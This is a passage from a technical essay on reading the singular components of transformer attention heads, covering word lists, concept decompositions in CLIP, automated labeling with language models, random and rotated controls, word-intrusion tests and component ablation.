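| fire, fire | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| fire, court | 0.50 | −0.32 | 0.18 |

The total score distinguishes a repeated word from a different one, but component 1 scores both pairs equally, and its list ranks all four words the same. The whole matrix implements the rule "attend to the same word", but neither component does so alone.

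No trained head is an exact identity matrix, but most QK matrices in GPT-2 small have fairly flat spectra, so near ties like this may be common. An OV matrix that copies whatever it reads has the same problem, which may be one reason the copying heads in Pythia had less readable lists than the factual ones. Comparing each component's read and write lists can reveal such a head. In GPT-2 small's last layer, Molina found a head whose two lists resembled each other and described it as the identity function.

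Molina also passed common nouns through whole QK matrices to see which tokens each head would attend to. Three heads in layer 0 returned the noun itself. Another returned "Show" and "bed" for "time", and "wild" for "life", apparently matching each noun to the first half of a compound ("showtime", "bedtime" and "wildlife"). A fifth head linked "world" to "1914" and "Churchill". Molina found no such patterns in layers 5 and 11.

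Molina found a few individual QK components that were readable as pairs, but doesn't give a count. In one, the tokens "self", "class" and "import" on one side matched "Python" on the other. In the last layer, the directions for the attending position had the same themes as the OV components, such as punctuation and gender, but the directions for the position receiving attention had no clear pattern. These readable components are exceptions to Millidge and Black's experience.

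Word lists also don't show when a component matches tokens by position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector, so a QK component can respond to a token's position rather than its identity. The QK components leave out some of what determines a head's attention. Molina points out that a bias in the query weights adds a term outside the QK matrix that raises attention to certain tokens from every position.

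### Early heads write for later layers

An early head can affect the prediction through a later one. Suppose an early component writes one unit along v at some position, and v barely changes any token's score. A later head has a component with read direction u′, write direction v′ and singular value 5, where v·u′ = 0.8. If the later head gives that position an attention weight of 0.5, it writes 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 = 2 units along v′. If v′ is the fire direction from the earlier example, this raises the score of "fire" by 1.8, an effect that the early component's own list would not show.

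This suggests describing an early component by finding the later components that read its output and looking at their lists. The overlap between the early component's output direction and the later component's read direction needs to be well above chance. If GPT-2 medium's OV components all had random read directions, the largest overlap with a random output direction would be about 0.13. Even a large overlap shows only that the later head could use the output, since the two components may never be active on the same text.

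Early heads probably deal with word fragments, because the model has to join the pieces of a split word before it can process the word's meaning. Millidge and Black thought the early attention layers probably do much of this joining, along with basic syntax. They also suspected that the first few layers make large changes to the vectors, later layers refine them, and the last layer converts them to output form in one large step. If so, most heads write in a form that the unembedding was never trained to decode.

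An accurate list of output words for one component can still give a poor idea of what its layer does, because the layer adds together the outputs of all its heads. When Molina passed nouns through the OV matrices of layer 5, most heads preserved the meaning of "life" and "world", but the sum of all the heads changed it drastically, with no clear pattern. In the last layer, most heads returned seemingly arbitrary words, yet their sum preserved the noun. Heads that promoted "the", "and" and commas had the largest outputs, and the other heads apparently counteracted them.

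### Directions the unembedding barely registers

The unembedding has its own singular value decomposition, with axes eⱼ and strengths sⱼ. For a write direction v, the sum of the squared token scores is

Σⱼ sⱼ² (v·eⱼ)².

If v lies mostly along axes where sⱼ is small, every score is close to zero. Sorting still gives a top ten, but the scores differ very little. They also differ very little if v raises them all almost equally. A reader can check for both cases by comparing the standard deviation of v's scores over the vocabulary with that of random directions' scores.

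A component that writes in such a direction can still change the prediction, because the final layer normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length. Suppose the final vector has length 10 and a component adds 7.5 units at a right angle to it, in a direction that does not affect the unembedding's output. The new length is 12.5, so the rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector to 80% of its former size. A score difference of 5 between "fire" and "court" becomes 4, and the odds in favor of "fire" fall from about 148 to 1 to about 55 to 1, so the component makes the prediction less certain without promoting any particular word.

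One direction has no effect on any later layer or on the unembedding, because layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, which removes anything written equally to all of them. *From Weights to Concepts* therefore removes this direction from the weights of CLIP before decomposing them. Without this step, a component could have a large singular value because it writes strongly in a direction that layer normalization then removes.

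### Converting a component to words and back

Millidge and Black noticed that a list of a singular vector's top tokens loses much of the vector's direction. When they converted the top tokens back into a single vector, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, so about a quarter of its squared length lay along the original direction. They didn't know why the similarity was so low, although converting the tokens back with the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix worked better than using the embedding matrix.

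Much of the loss could come from using so few tokens, whatever the direction means. Suppose the 50,257 token vectors had equal lengths and random directions in 1,024 dimensions. The ten tokens closest to a random v would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, but their average would have a cosine of about 0.35, because averaging cancels much of what is perpendicular to v. With twenty tokens, it would be about 0.45. Real token vectors aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a result near 0.5 may be weak evidence about whether the component has a theme.

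A readable list can do worse in this test. If the top tokens are all variants of "woman", their vectors point in similar directions, so averaging them cancels little of what they contain but v doesn't.

### Describing image heads as sums of concepts

*From Weights to Concepts* describes a component as a weighted sum of phrases rather than a list of its nearest tokens. Its method, SITH, applies to the image part of CLIP, which maps pictures and texts into one shared space. SITH decomposes each head's OV matrix, projects the write directions into that space and compares them with 1.35 million phrases from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Before the comparison, it subtracts the average image and the average phrase, because CLIP places the two kinds of input in separate regions.

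A sum of dictionary phrases can describe combinations that a list of the nearest phrases would miss. If a component represents a red apple and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", a nearest-phrase search may return just one of them. Similarly, a language model's word list that mixes fruit with colors might describe one combined idea rather than two unrelated ones.

The selection method, called COMP, adds one phrase at a time. It first picks the phrase closest to the component and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a remainder r. It then gives every other phrase γ the score

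r·γ + λ × (the average of γ·γⱼ over the phrases γⱼ already chosen).

The first term favors phrases that explain what is still missing, and the second favors coherence by giving higher scores to phrases that resemble those already chosen. After each choice, COMP recalculates all the weights, keeping them nonnegative, and updates r. It stops at a set number of phrases, often five with λ = 0.3.

The phrases for the strongest component of head 8 in layer 23 are "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". For a component in layer 20, they are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". This second component is evidently about the number two, but a reader could miss that in a shorter list.

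The paper measures readability by asking GPT-5-mini to rate each set of phrases from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly coherent), and fidelity by the cosine similarity between the component and its reconstruction. In the plotted results for 5 to 50 phrases, choosing the phrases nearest the component gives high coherence but poor fidelity, and adding more phrases hardly improves the fidelity. Selecting for fit alone gives high fidelity but less coherent sets. COMP comes close to the better method on each measure. Both of its scores rise from layer 20 to layer 23, and the read directions fit slightly less well than the write directions.

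None of the methods reconstructs every component, even with 50 phrases. The paper suggests that some components contain noise or information that has no name. But replacing the write directions in the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed CLIP's accuracy on four image-classification datasets. This supports the descriptions as a group, though the strong components probably affect accuracy the most, so the test might not reveal a poor description of a weak one.

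### Can a reward for coherence hide a blend?

COMP's coherence term can make a blended component look clean. Suppose a component is 0.8 "fire" and 0.6 "court", with the two directions at right angles. COMP picks "fire" first, which leaves 0.6 of "court". Suppose also that "flame" has a cosine of 0.9 with "fire" and 0 with "court". With λ = 0.3, the coherence term is too weak to hide the blend, because "flame" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 while "court" scores 0.6, so COMP picks "court" next.

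Suppose the component is an even mixture of 25 unrelated subjects, each with a weight of 0.2. After COMP picks "fire", each of the other 24 subjects scores 0.2, but "flame" still scores 0.27. COMP therefore picks "flame" and then other words for fire, producing a coherent list even though the component has no main subject. If lower-ranked components blend many features, they are the most likely to have this problem.

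The fidelity score can reveal when a coherent list describes only part of a mixture. The fire words reconstruct the mixture with a cosine of only 0.2, while five phrases chosen for fit alone would cover five subjects and reach 0.45. A large improvement when λ is set to zero therefore suggests that the coherent list leaves out other subjects. Each component needs its own check, because averages over a layer can hide a coherent list that fits poorly.

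The weights also show how much each phrase contributes to the fit. In a component about beaches, "southern california" makes the list look more coherent but contributes almost nothing, because its weight is only 0.02, compared with 0.13 for "ocean beach".

COMP leaves some blends visible. The fourth-strongest component of a head about materials has phrases including "comforting drink", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", and the paper labels it "steel + drink". The fifth-strongest component of another head has the label "miscellaneous objects", with phrases about wrists, jackets and mugs.

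High fidelity doesn't prove that a component is meaningful, because with so many phrases to choose from, some combination will fit even a random direction fairly well. If the phrases pointed in random directions in CLIP's 768-dimensional shared space, choosing them for fit alone would reconstruct a random direction with a cosine of about 0.39 from five phrases and about 0.9 from fifty. Real phrases cluster, which should lower these numbers. Running random directions through COMP would give the proper baseline.

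SITH covers all 4,096 components in the last four layers, but the paper reports its scores by layer, not by rank, and its detailed examples are the five strongest components of selected heads. It therefore doesn't show whether weaker components are less readable. It also doesn't show that better descriptions make unreadable components readable, since the nearest-phrase lists already had high coherence ratings. The main improvement is that the descriptions are more complete.

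### Describing components by what activates them

The paper also searched 12 million captioned images for those that best matched each component, and an AI model that can see images rated them as matching the phrases well. In one head that responds to letters, phrases such as "dbcs", "dasc" and "dohcs" look like noise without the matching images, which have watermarks containing those letters.

Cho and colleagues did something similar with text. They took the three strongest components of every QK and OV matrix in Llama 3.2-1B and treated both directions of each component, with both signs, as possible features, which gives 12,288 directions across the model's 512 heads. They ran 5 million tokens of text through the model, recorded how far its internal vectors pointed along each direction, and asked a language model to explain the 16 strongest examples for each direction.

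Each explanation's score measures how well it separated 8 examples that activated the direction from 20 random ones that didn't. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of selected examples that activate the direction with the share of activating examples that the explanation finds.

| Head | Direction | Explanation, shortened | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 11 | QK 1, attending position | Years or numbers | 0.96 |
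| Layer 2, head 11 | QK 1, position receiving attention | "pre" and "post" | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 25 | QK 2, attending position | Festivals, especially Christmas | 0.96 |
| Layer 11, head 25 | QK 2, position receiving attention | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 25 | OV 2, read direction | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| Layer 11, head 25 | QK 1, position receiving attention | "Inc", file extensions and places such as NY | 0.67 |

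These are selected examples. Across all the directions, many explanations scored zero, possibly because the directions represent abstract functions that the method cannot describe in words. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction, but this is a low baseline. With 8 activating examples out of 28, labeling every example as activating would score 0.44, and guessing by coin toss about 0.36. Cho and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't prove a direction is meaningful, since the same method can produce plausible explanations for random features.

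Text that activates a component can reveal a role that its output words do not, as with the holiday component. The head attends strongly from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the component's singular value to zero weakened that attention. The same head's first QK component concerns places, so a single label for the head would miss one of its roles.

For OV components, the explanations in the table describe the read direction, while the usual word list describes the write direction. Text that activates a write direction is harder to interpret because it shows where that direction is present before the head writes anything.

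The 16 examples are also the strongest from 5 million tokens. If a component blends several subjects, all 16 may come from one of them, in which case the explanation will make the component look cleaner than it is.

Some components may track a property that neither tokens nor a topic would reveal, such as how much information a word carries. Cho and colleagues estimated this for 800 words by measuring how much each one changed the model's answers to a set of questions. The internal vectors of more informative words tended to have larger dot products with the strongest read directions, especially those for the position that receives attention and those of the OV matrix. But longer vectors would score higher on any direction, so repeating the comparison with random directions would show how much of the effect is due to length.

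The descriptions of QK components are the best evidence that activating text can explain components that word lists don't. But Cho and colleagues didn't print word lists for the same components, so their results don't show how many can be explained only by activating text. They also examined only the first three components of each matrix, which leaves out the other 61 in each head of Llama 3.2-1B, including all the lower-ranked ones.

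## Scoring labels and ruling out chance

Cho and colleagues used a language model to explain the text that activates a component. In 2022, Millidge and Black had used GPT-3 similarly to name the themes of word lists from the MLP layers. A language model can label thousands of lists cheaply, but like a person, it can find a theme in words grouped by chance.

### GPT-3 as a labeler

Millidge and Black took the 30 strongest components from each input and output matrix in every MLP layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. The three models have 72 layers in total, which gives 4,320 components. They wrote the GPT-3 prompt as a transcript of correct answers to a verbal aptitude test, starting with six worked examples, two with a theme and four without. GPT-3 then had to generate either a description of what most of the words in a new list had in common or a statement that they shared no meaning.

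A second prompt, the verifier, showed GPT-3 the list and the proposed theme and asked whether they matched. A component counted as readable only if the first prompt produced a theme and the verifier accepted it.

The worked examples in the prompt strongly affected GPT-3's answers. It invented themes for meaningless lists when too many examples were positive, and called every list meaningless when too many were negative. If one example was about fire, it tended to find fire in other lists too. To counter the invented themes, Millidge and Black used mostly negative examples and added the verifier, though the verifier also rejected some sensible labels. Sampling several answers didn't help, because GPT-3 kept giving the same wrong ones. Millidge and Black had no correct labels to test against, so they spot-checked each prompt on lists they already knew. They thought some bias towards finding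 themes remained.

GPT-3 rated about 40 to 50% of components as readable in the early layers and 80 to 90% in the later ones. The hand count also rose with depth. GPT-3's share hardly changed with rank, staying at about 70 to 80% from component 1 to component 30 in all three models, whereas the hand count for GPT-2 medium's input matrices was low at both ends of the ranking.

### Why the two counts disagree

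The GPT-3 count stops at component 30, so it leaves out the last ten ranks of the hand count, where some of the decline may occur.

The disagreement about component 1 may come from the worked example that gives "prepositions" as the theme of a list of common tokens. Only five of the list's 15 tokens are prepositions, so the label would fall below the hand readers' threshold of 70 to 80%. GPT-3 probably copied this lenient labeling, but this is an inference, because Millidge and Black don't report how it labeled component 1 without the example.

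The verifier's examples also set a different standard from the hand count. In one, the approved theme for a list that includes "lost", "vanished" and "hopeless" is "verbs", although the hand readers tended to reject very broad themes. In another, the approved verdict is that the list has no shared meaning, although ten of its 15 tokens relate to air or flight, such as "balloon", "Wings" and "FAA".

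A labeler that was equally lenient at every rank would make a decline in readability look smaller, but the decline would still be detectable. Suppose the true share of readable components falls from 80% to 50%, and the labeler accepts 90% of readable lists and 40% of meaningless ones. The labeler would report a fall from 80% to 65%. Each rank in the GPT-3 count combines 144 components, so random variation is about 4 percentage points, small enough for a 15-point fall to show.

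A labeler that accepted many more meaningless lists could hide the fall in readability, but GPT-3's results in the early layers make that unlikely. If GPT-3 accepted 60% of meaningless lists, it should have called at least 60% of components readable in every layer, but in the early layers it called only 40 to 50% readable. The flat curve therefore suggests that readability changes little over the first 30 ranks, or that GPT-3 accepted meaningless lists more often at some ranks than at others.

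### How many false themes to expect

Even a fairly accurate labeler makes many mistakes across a whole model. If none of GPT-2 medium's 24,576 attention-head components had a theme and the labeler wrongly accepted 10% of them, it would report about 2,460 false themes.

The more useful question is how often a reported theme is real. Let p be the share of components that are readable, s the share of readable components that the labeler accepts, and f the share of meaningless ones that it accepts. The chance that a positive label is correct is

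sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

With s = 90% and f = 10%, a thousand components would give these results:

| Readable components | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Chance that a positive label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The labeler is equally good in all three rows, but two of every three themes it reports in the last row are false. If readable components become rarer down the ranking, as people who interpret attention heads report, the same label is weaker evidence of a real theme in component 60 than in component 10. A label is also weaker evidence in early layers if readable components are rarer there.

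Having two lists per component makes false positives more likely. If a component counts as readable when either list passes, and each meaningless list has an independent 10% chance of passing, then 19% of meaningless components will count as readable. Adding a verifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first check. If each check accepts 30% of meaningless lists, both will accept 9% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 30% when their mistakes are identical. Millidge and Black used GPT-3 for both checks and showed the verifier the proposed theme, so the two checks probably shared many mistakes.

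If the error rates are known, a reader can correct the total. When a labeler accepts a share q of all components, the share that is really readable is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If a labeler with the error rates in the table accepts 14% of the components in some range of ranks, this suggests that only 5% are readable. Running the labeler on lists with no theme gives an estimate of f, and running it on lists made up around a known theme gives an estimate of s.

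Labeling every component no longer costs much. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open-source labeling library, reports that language models write explanations similar to human ones. It estimates that explaining 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. At that price per item, labeling both lists for every attention-head component in GPT-2 medium would cost about $43.

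A labeler can also check its explanations against examples that it did not use to write them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* does this for individual weights, using a pipeline that writes a short account of when a weight matters and checks it on held-out data. The pipeline found 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights interpretable in two models trained to have few nonzero weights, but only 5 to 9% in two ordinary models. These low figures suggest that the pipeline rejects most meaningless weights, because if it accepted 10% of them, it would have reported at least about 10% of weights as interpretable. However, a small number of false positives could still make up much of the total for the ordinary models.

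### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, and recommends running each method on a network known to lack the mechanism being tested for.

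The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

Its experiment with place names is closer to the problem with word lists. Probes predicted the places' coordinates from the token vectors of Pythia-160M, before any layer had processed them, and explained about 45% of the variation. After the vectors passed through layers with random weights, the probes still explained about 38%. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than this, so training added something, but much of the geography was already in the token vectors. Part of the theme in a head's list of cities can likewise come from the vocabulary.

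Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with automatic explanations of sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they had Llama 3.1-70B write explanations for 100 features. To score an explanation, they marked tokens in example texts and had Llama identify which markings fitted the feature.

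In many settings, explanations of features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the networks with random weights, the same token always started with the same vector, so an autoencoder could find a feature that responded only to that token, and such a feature is easy to explain.

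Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while features in models with random weights usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that average explanation scores don't show what autoencoders learn from training, not that autoencoders learn nothing from it.

Commenters in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accepted the results but attributed them to the scoring method. One noted that the three sample features for the random networks in the paper's appendix all responded to single tokens. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment that found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, though its researchers couldn't make sense of most of the other features. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that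 the 2023 study's explanation scores separated trained from random models, and they saw a similar gap in their own smallest models. Another commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but randomized part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the read directions at random values and trained only the write directions and the threshold at which each feature became active. Another fixed the write directions instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Random directions in a trained model can therefore get good explanations, which supports Cho and colleagues' warning about their own scores.

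### Choosing a control

The right control depends on how one describes the component. An untrained network is a demanding control for descriptions based on activating text, but a weak one for word lists. Before training, the token vectors in the unembedding are random, so related words don't cluster, and each list is a random sample of the vocabulary. Labeling these lists measures only how often a reader finds themes in unrelated words.

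A better control keeps the trained unembedding and randomizes only the head, much as Millidge and Black did with random Gaussian matrices. Each singular vector of such a matrix is equally likely to point in any direction, and the same is true of a head whose value and output weights are random Gaussian numbers. A reader can therefore get equivalent lists without decomposing anything, by drawing a vector of 1,024 Gaussian numbers and scaling it to length 1.

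Small groups of related words will appear by chance in the lists from random directions, because related tokens have similar vectors. Suppose the vectors for "woman" and "Woman" have a cosine of 0.8, and scores along random directions follow a bell curve. If one of the two is among the top ten of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the other is there too about 20% of the time, compared with 0.02% for an unrelated token. A lenient labeler may accept these groups as themes.

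| Control for word lists | What it keeps | What a real theme must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | The vocabulary | The tendency to see themes in any set of words |
| Random directions | The trained unembedding | Clusters of related token vectors |
| Random directions that follow the residual stream's covariance | The unembedding and the stream's main axes of variation | Themes common to the directions the model uses most |
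| Random rotation within the head's span | The unembedding and all the directions the head can write in | The general subject of the head |

The third control uses random vectors with the same covariance as the residual stream on ordinary text. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as one way to set the random directions in their autoencoders. Matching the covariance matters for word lists because a model may use some directions, such as those related to token frequency, much more than others.

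The last control tests whether the singular components are special within their head. It takes the matrix V, whose rows are the head's 64 write directions, and multiplies it by a random 64-by-64 rotation Q. The rows of QV are new directions within the same span. Each one mixes all 64 components, and the closest component typically accounts for only about a tenth of its squared length.

If the rotated lists are as readable as the originals, the head has a subject, but the decomposition hasn't found distinct topics within it. This could happen in a head about places, where mixing a component for countries with one for cities would still give a list of places. In layer 22's head 3, by contrast, rotation would mix frost with animals and fire, so the original lists should be much more readable than the rotated ones.

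*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them, from the need for a control. A researcher can therefore scan word lists for a head to study without one, but needs a control to claim that 70% of the head's components are readable.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers faced the same problem with topic models before it came up with attention heads. A topic model sorts the words of a large collection of texts into topics, which people usually inspect as short word lists. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) observed that users generally assumed these topics were meaningful, and designed tests of whether they were.

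Mayhew (2013) describes the researchers' word-intrusion test. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added one that was improbable there but probable in another topic. They then shuffled the six words and asked online workers to pick the intruder. In "flame, smoke, court, burn, ash, fire", "court" is easy to pick out. If the five original words have nothing in common, the workers can only guess.

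The test suits singular components because it has a correct answer, which Millidge and Black lacked when they checked GPT-3. It also doesn't ask for a theme, so a person or a language model can't pass by inventing one. A guess is right one time in six, so if five readers guess independently, at least four will be right about 0.33% of the time. Across GPT-2 medium, with one list per component, that would produce about 80 false passes, compared with about 2,460 for the labeler that accepts 10% of meaningless components.

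Readers may pick the same intruder for the wrong reason, for example because it is the only capitalized word. The intruder should therefore match the other words in frequency, capitalization and leading space. The five words should also be distinct, because a list like "Woman, woman, woman" makes any intruder obvious.

The result also depends on where the intruder comes from. An intruder from another head tests whether a list has a theme at all. One from another component of the same head tests whether the list's theme differs from those of its neighbors, so readers might fail even though every list has a clear theme. In a head about places, for example, the intruder could also be a place.

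Later work on topic models often replaced human judges with automatic coherence scores, which depend on how often the listed words occur together in a reference collection. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with human ratings and word intrusion for one classical and two neural topic models. In some cases, the automatic scores showed a winning model and the human judgments did not. Researchers had developed the scores for classical models and had not checked them against human judgments on neural ones.

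Researchers who check an automatic component labeler only on strong components from late layers, where themes are clear, don't know its error rates for lower-ranked ones. They need to check it against human judgments separately in each part of the ranking where they want to use it.

### Themes from word counts alone

A list can pass all of these tests without showing that the model uses its theme. A commenter on Millidge and Black's post pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old method for searching documents, also produces readable components. It builds a table of how often each word appears in each document, gives less weight to very common words, and applies the singular value decomposition.

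Four short news reports are enough to show the effect, leaving out the weighting:

| Word | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| flame | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| court | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| judge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 1. The first component gives equal weight to "fire" and "flame", and the second to "court" and "judge". Of the remaining two, one can contrast "fire" with "flame" and the other "court" with "judge". But because their singular values are tied, the software may blend them into a component with "fire" and "court" at the top. Word counts alone can therefore produce clear lists at the top of the ranking and mixed lists at the bottom.

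Language models learn from the same kind of statistics, so a theme in a head's word list may reflect only which words tend to occur together. Such a theme would still be learned, since random weights would not produce it, but it would be weak evidence of what the head computes. The commenter also suggested the opposite reading, that much of what people call semantic processing may consist of simple word associations.

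The commenter proposed that the loose associations in early layers might match those found by latent semantic analysis, while later layers might contain relationships that word counts don't show as directly. A test could run latent semantic analysis on a large text collection and compare its word lists with those from heads at different depths. A component whose theme doesn't appear in the word counts would be better evidence that the model has learned more than simple associations.

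### A blind test for one head

A reader can combine these safeguards in a test of a single head in GPT-2 medium. Judging the lists takes one person a little over two hours, at 20 seconds each.

1. Choose the head and fix the rules before printing any lists, including how to treat spelling variants and whether to correct for token frequency. Apply the same rules to every list.
2. Make both lists for each of the 64 components, which gives 128 lists. Make another 128 from 64 rotated directions within the head's span, and 128 more from 64 random directions in the residual stream.
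3. Write 20 extra lists by hand, each with one clear theme. These show how often the judge recognizes a theme that is really there.
4. Turn every list into a word-intrusion question, with an intruder from another head in the same layer. Have a script shuffle the questions and hide where each list came from.
5. After the judge has answered all of them, count the correct answers for components 1 to 16, 17 to 32, 33 to 48 and 49 to 64.

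To compare components 49 to 64 with the rotated directions, pool the 16 components with the 64 rotated directions and draw 16 of the 80 at random, keeping both lists of each direction together. Count the correct answers in the draw, and repeat this 999 times. If k of the draws do at least as well as the real components, the p-value is

(1 + k) / (999 + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula for comparisons with random controls. The added 1s keep the p-value above zero. The whole test compares four groups of components with two controls, for a total of eight comparisons, so each p-value should be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

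If the lowest-ranked group scores higher than the random directions but not the rotated ones, the head's output has a theme, but these components don't divide it into distinct topics. If the group scores higher than neither control and the judge does well on the handwritten lists, the group's word lists have no theme that this judge could detect. Lists that blend two topics also fail the test, so a low score doesn't distinguish them from noise.

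Results from a single head can show only large differences. If the judge finds the intruder in 30% of the control lists, a group of 16 components must reach about 53% to pass. A reader would have to combine results from about five heads to detect an advantage of ten percentage points.

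## Testing components in the running model

A component can pass a blind reading test and still have no effect on what the model predicts. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to run the model on text, measure what the component adds to the residual stream, then alter that amount and see whether the predictions change.

### Contribution and singular value

For an attention weight α and an input vector x, component i adds

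α σᵢ (x·uᵢ) vᵢ

to the residual stream at the attending position. If the head attends to several positions, these amounts add up.

As the example with fire and court showed, a component with a smaller singular value can write more than one with a larger singular value. The write directions are at right angles, so the squared contributions add up to the squared length of the head's output, and a researcher can calculate each component's share. If only two components are active and they write 0.5 and 2.5 units, the second accounts for 96% of the squared length.

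The projections change from text to text, so ranking components by contribution requires a sample of texts. Recording both the average contribution and its variation helps, because a component that writes the same amount on every text can have a large average contribution without giving later layers any information that distinguishes one text from another.

A large contribution makes a component worth testing, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the component. Later layers may not use what the component writes, or another head may cancel it.

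### Deleting one component

Millidge and Black tested single components by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a head's OV matrix, which leaves the other components unchanged. They gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word, then deleted components of head 3 in layer 22 one at a time. Deleting the fire component lowered the log probability of "fire" much more than deleting others did. Deleting the ice component raised it, presumably because that component had been suppressing "fire" on this prompt.

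This is evidence that the word lists predict some of the components' effects, but it comes from one head and one prompt. Millidge and Black also found that deleting a component rarely changed the model's overall behavior. They attributed this to redundancy, with many layers doing similar work.

Redundancy can make a component look unused. Suppose the model scores "fire" 4 points above the next most likely word, and two components in different layers each add 3 points to that lead. Deleting either one leaves "fire" ahead by 1 point, so the top prediction doesn't change. Deleting both puts it 2 points behind. Measuring the change in the lead would reveal each component's effect, which counting changed predictions would miss.

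Other parts of the model can also compensate for a deletion. Earlier work on GPT-2 small found "backup" heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. In that case, even the score may barely change.

A reader of Millidge and Black's post asked what deleting all the unreadable components, or all the readable ones, would do. Millidge and Black hadn't tried it and suspected that it would do too much damage to be informative. No one appears to have published the experiment since. Researchers have instead chosen which components to delete by the size of their singular values, as in the tests on tenths of the spectrum, or by their effect on a task.

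The experiment would need to control for how much each deletion removes. If most of the unreadable components rank low, deleting them removes many components with small singular values, while deleting the readable ones removes fewer components with larger singular values. Matching the two groups by their total contribution on ordinary text would make the comparison fairer.

Another reader suggested collecting all the write directions related to fire across the model and removing them only from the direct path to the output, so that later heads and MLPs still receive them. Any drop in accuracy on sentences where the next word is "fire" would show how much of the prediction depends on these directions, even if no single component is essential.

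### Choosing components with a learned mask

Testing thousands of components one by one is slow and misses the effects of combinations. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi train a mask that selects components for a task. They decompose the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, after including the biases in each matrix. Every component gets a mask value between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the mask to keep the predictions close to the original model's and make the mask values as small as possible.

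They used three tasks:

- In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".
- In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that give a later year.

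| Task | Components kept | Divergence from the full model | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 86% |

A divergence of 0 would mean identical predictions. The pronoun result is the strongest, because accuracy hardly falls with only 3% of the components. The greater-than result is harder to judge. An exact match of 33% is low, but many years are valid answers, so the masked model could often differ from the original and still be right.

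Even a small share of the components is a large number. If the percentages cover all four kinds of matrix, about 3,200 of the 37,000 components remain for the indirect-object task.

The percentages also overstate how much the mask removes. A mask value of zero removes a component completely only in the QK matrices. In the OV and MLP matrices, the component still writes what it would have written on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, for example one with another name. In these matrices, the mask therefore finds the components that carry the difference between the two prompts, while the rest keep working much as usual.

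### A strong, readable component with a mask near zero

This distinction explains why the strongest OV component of head 7 in layer 11 has a mask value of almost zero on the paper's pronoun task, even though it has a singular value of 22.07 and a clear list of feminine words. The table compares it with four other components. The projections are averages and already include the attention weights. The second-to-last column is the singular value times the difference between the two projections.

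| Component | Top words | Singular value | Projection, "he" prompts | Projection, "she" prompts | Change in contribution | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, component 1 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| Layer 10, head 9, component 1 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Layer 9, head 7, component 2 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
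| Layer 11, head 8, component 24 | their, Their, THEY | 4.32 | −0.278 | −0.143 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Layer 6, head 3, component 31 | they, They, Them | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

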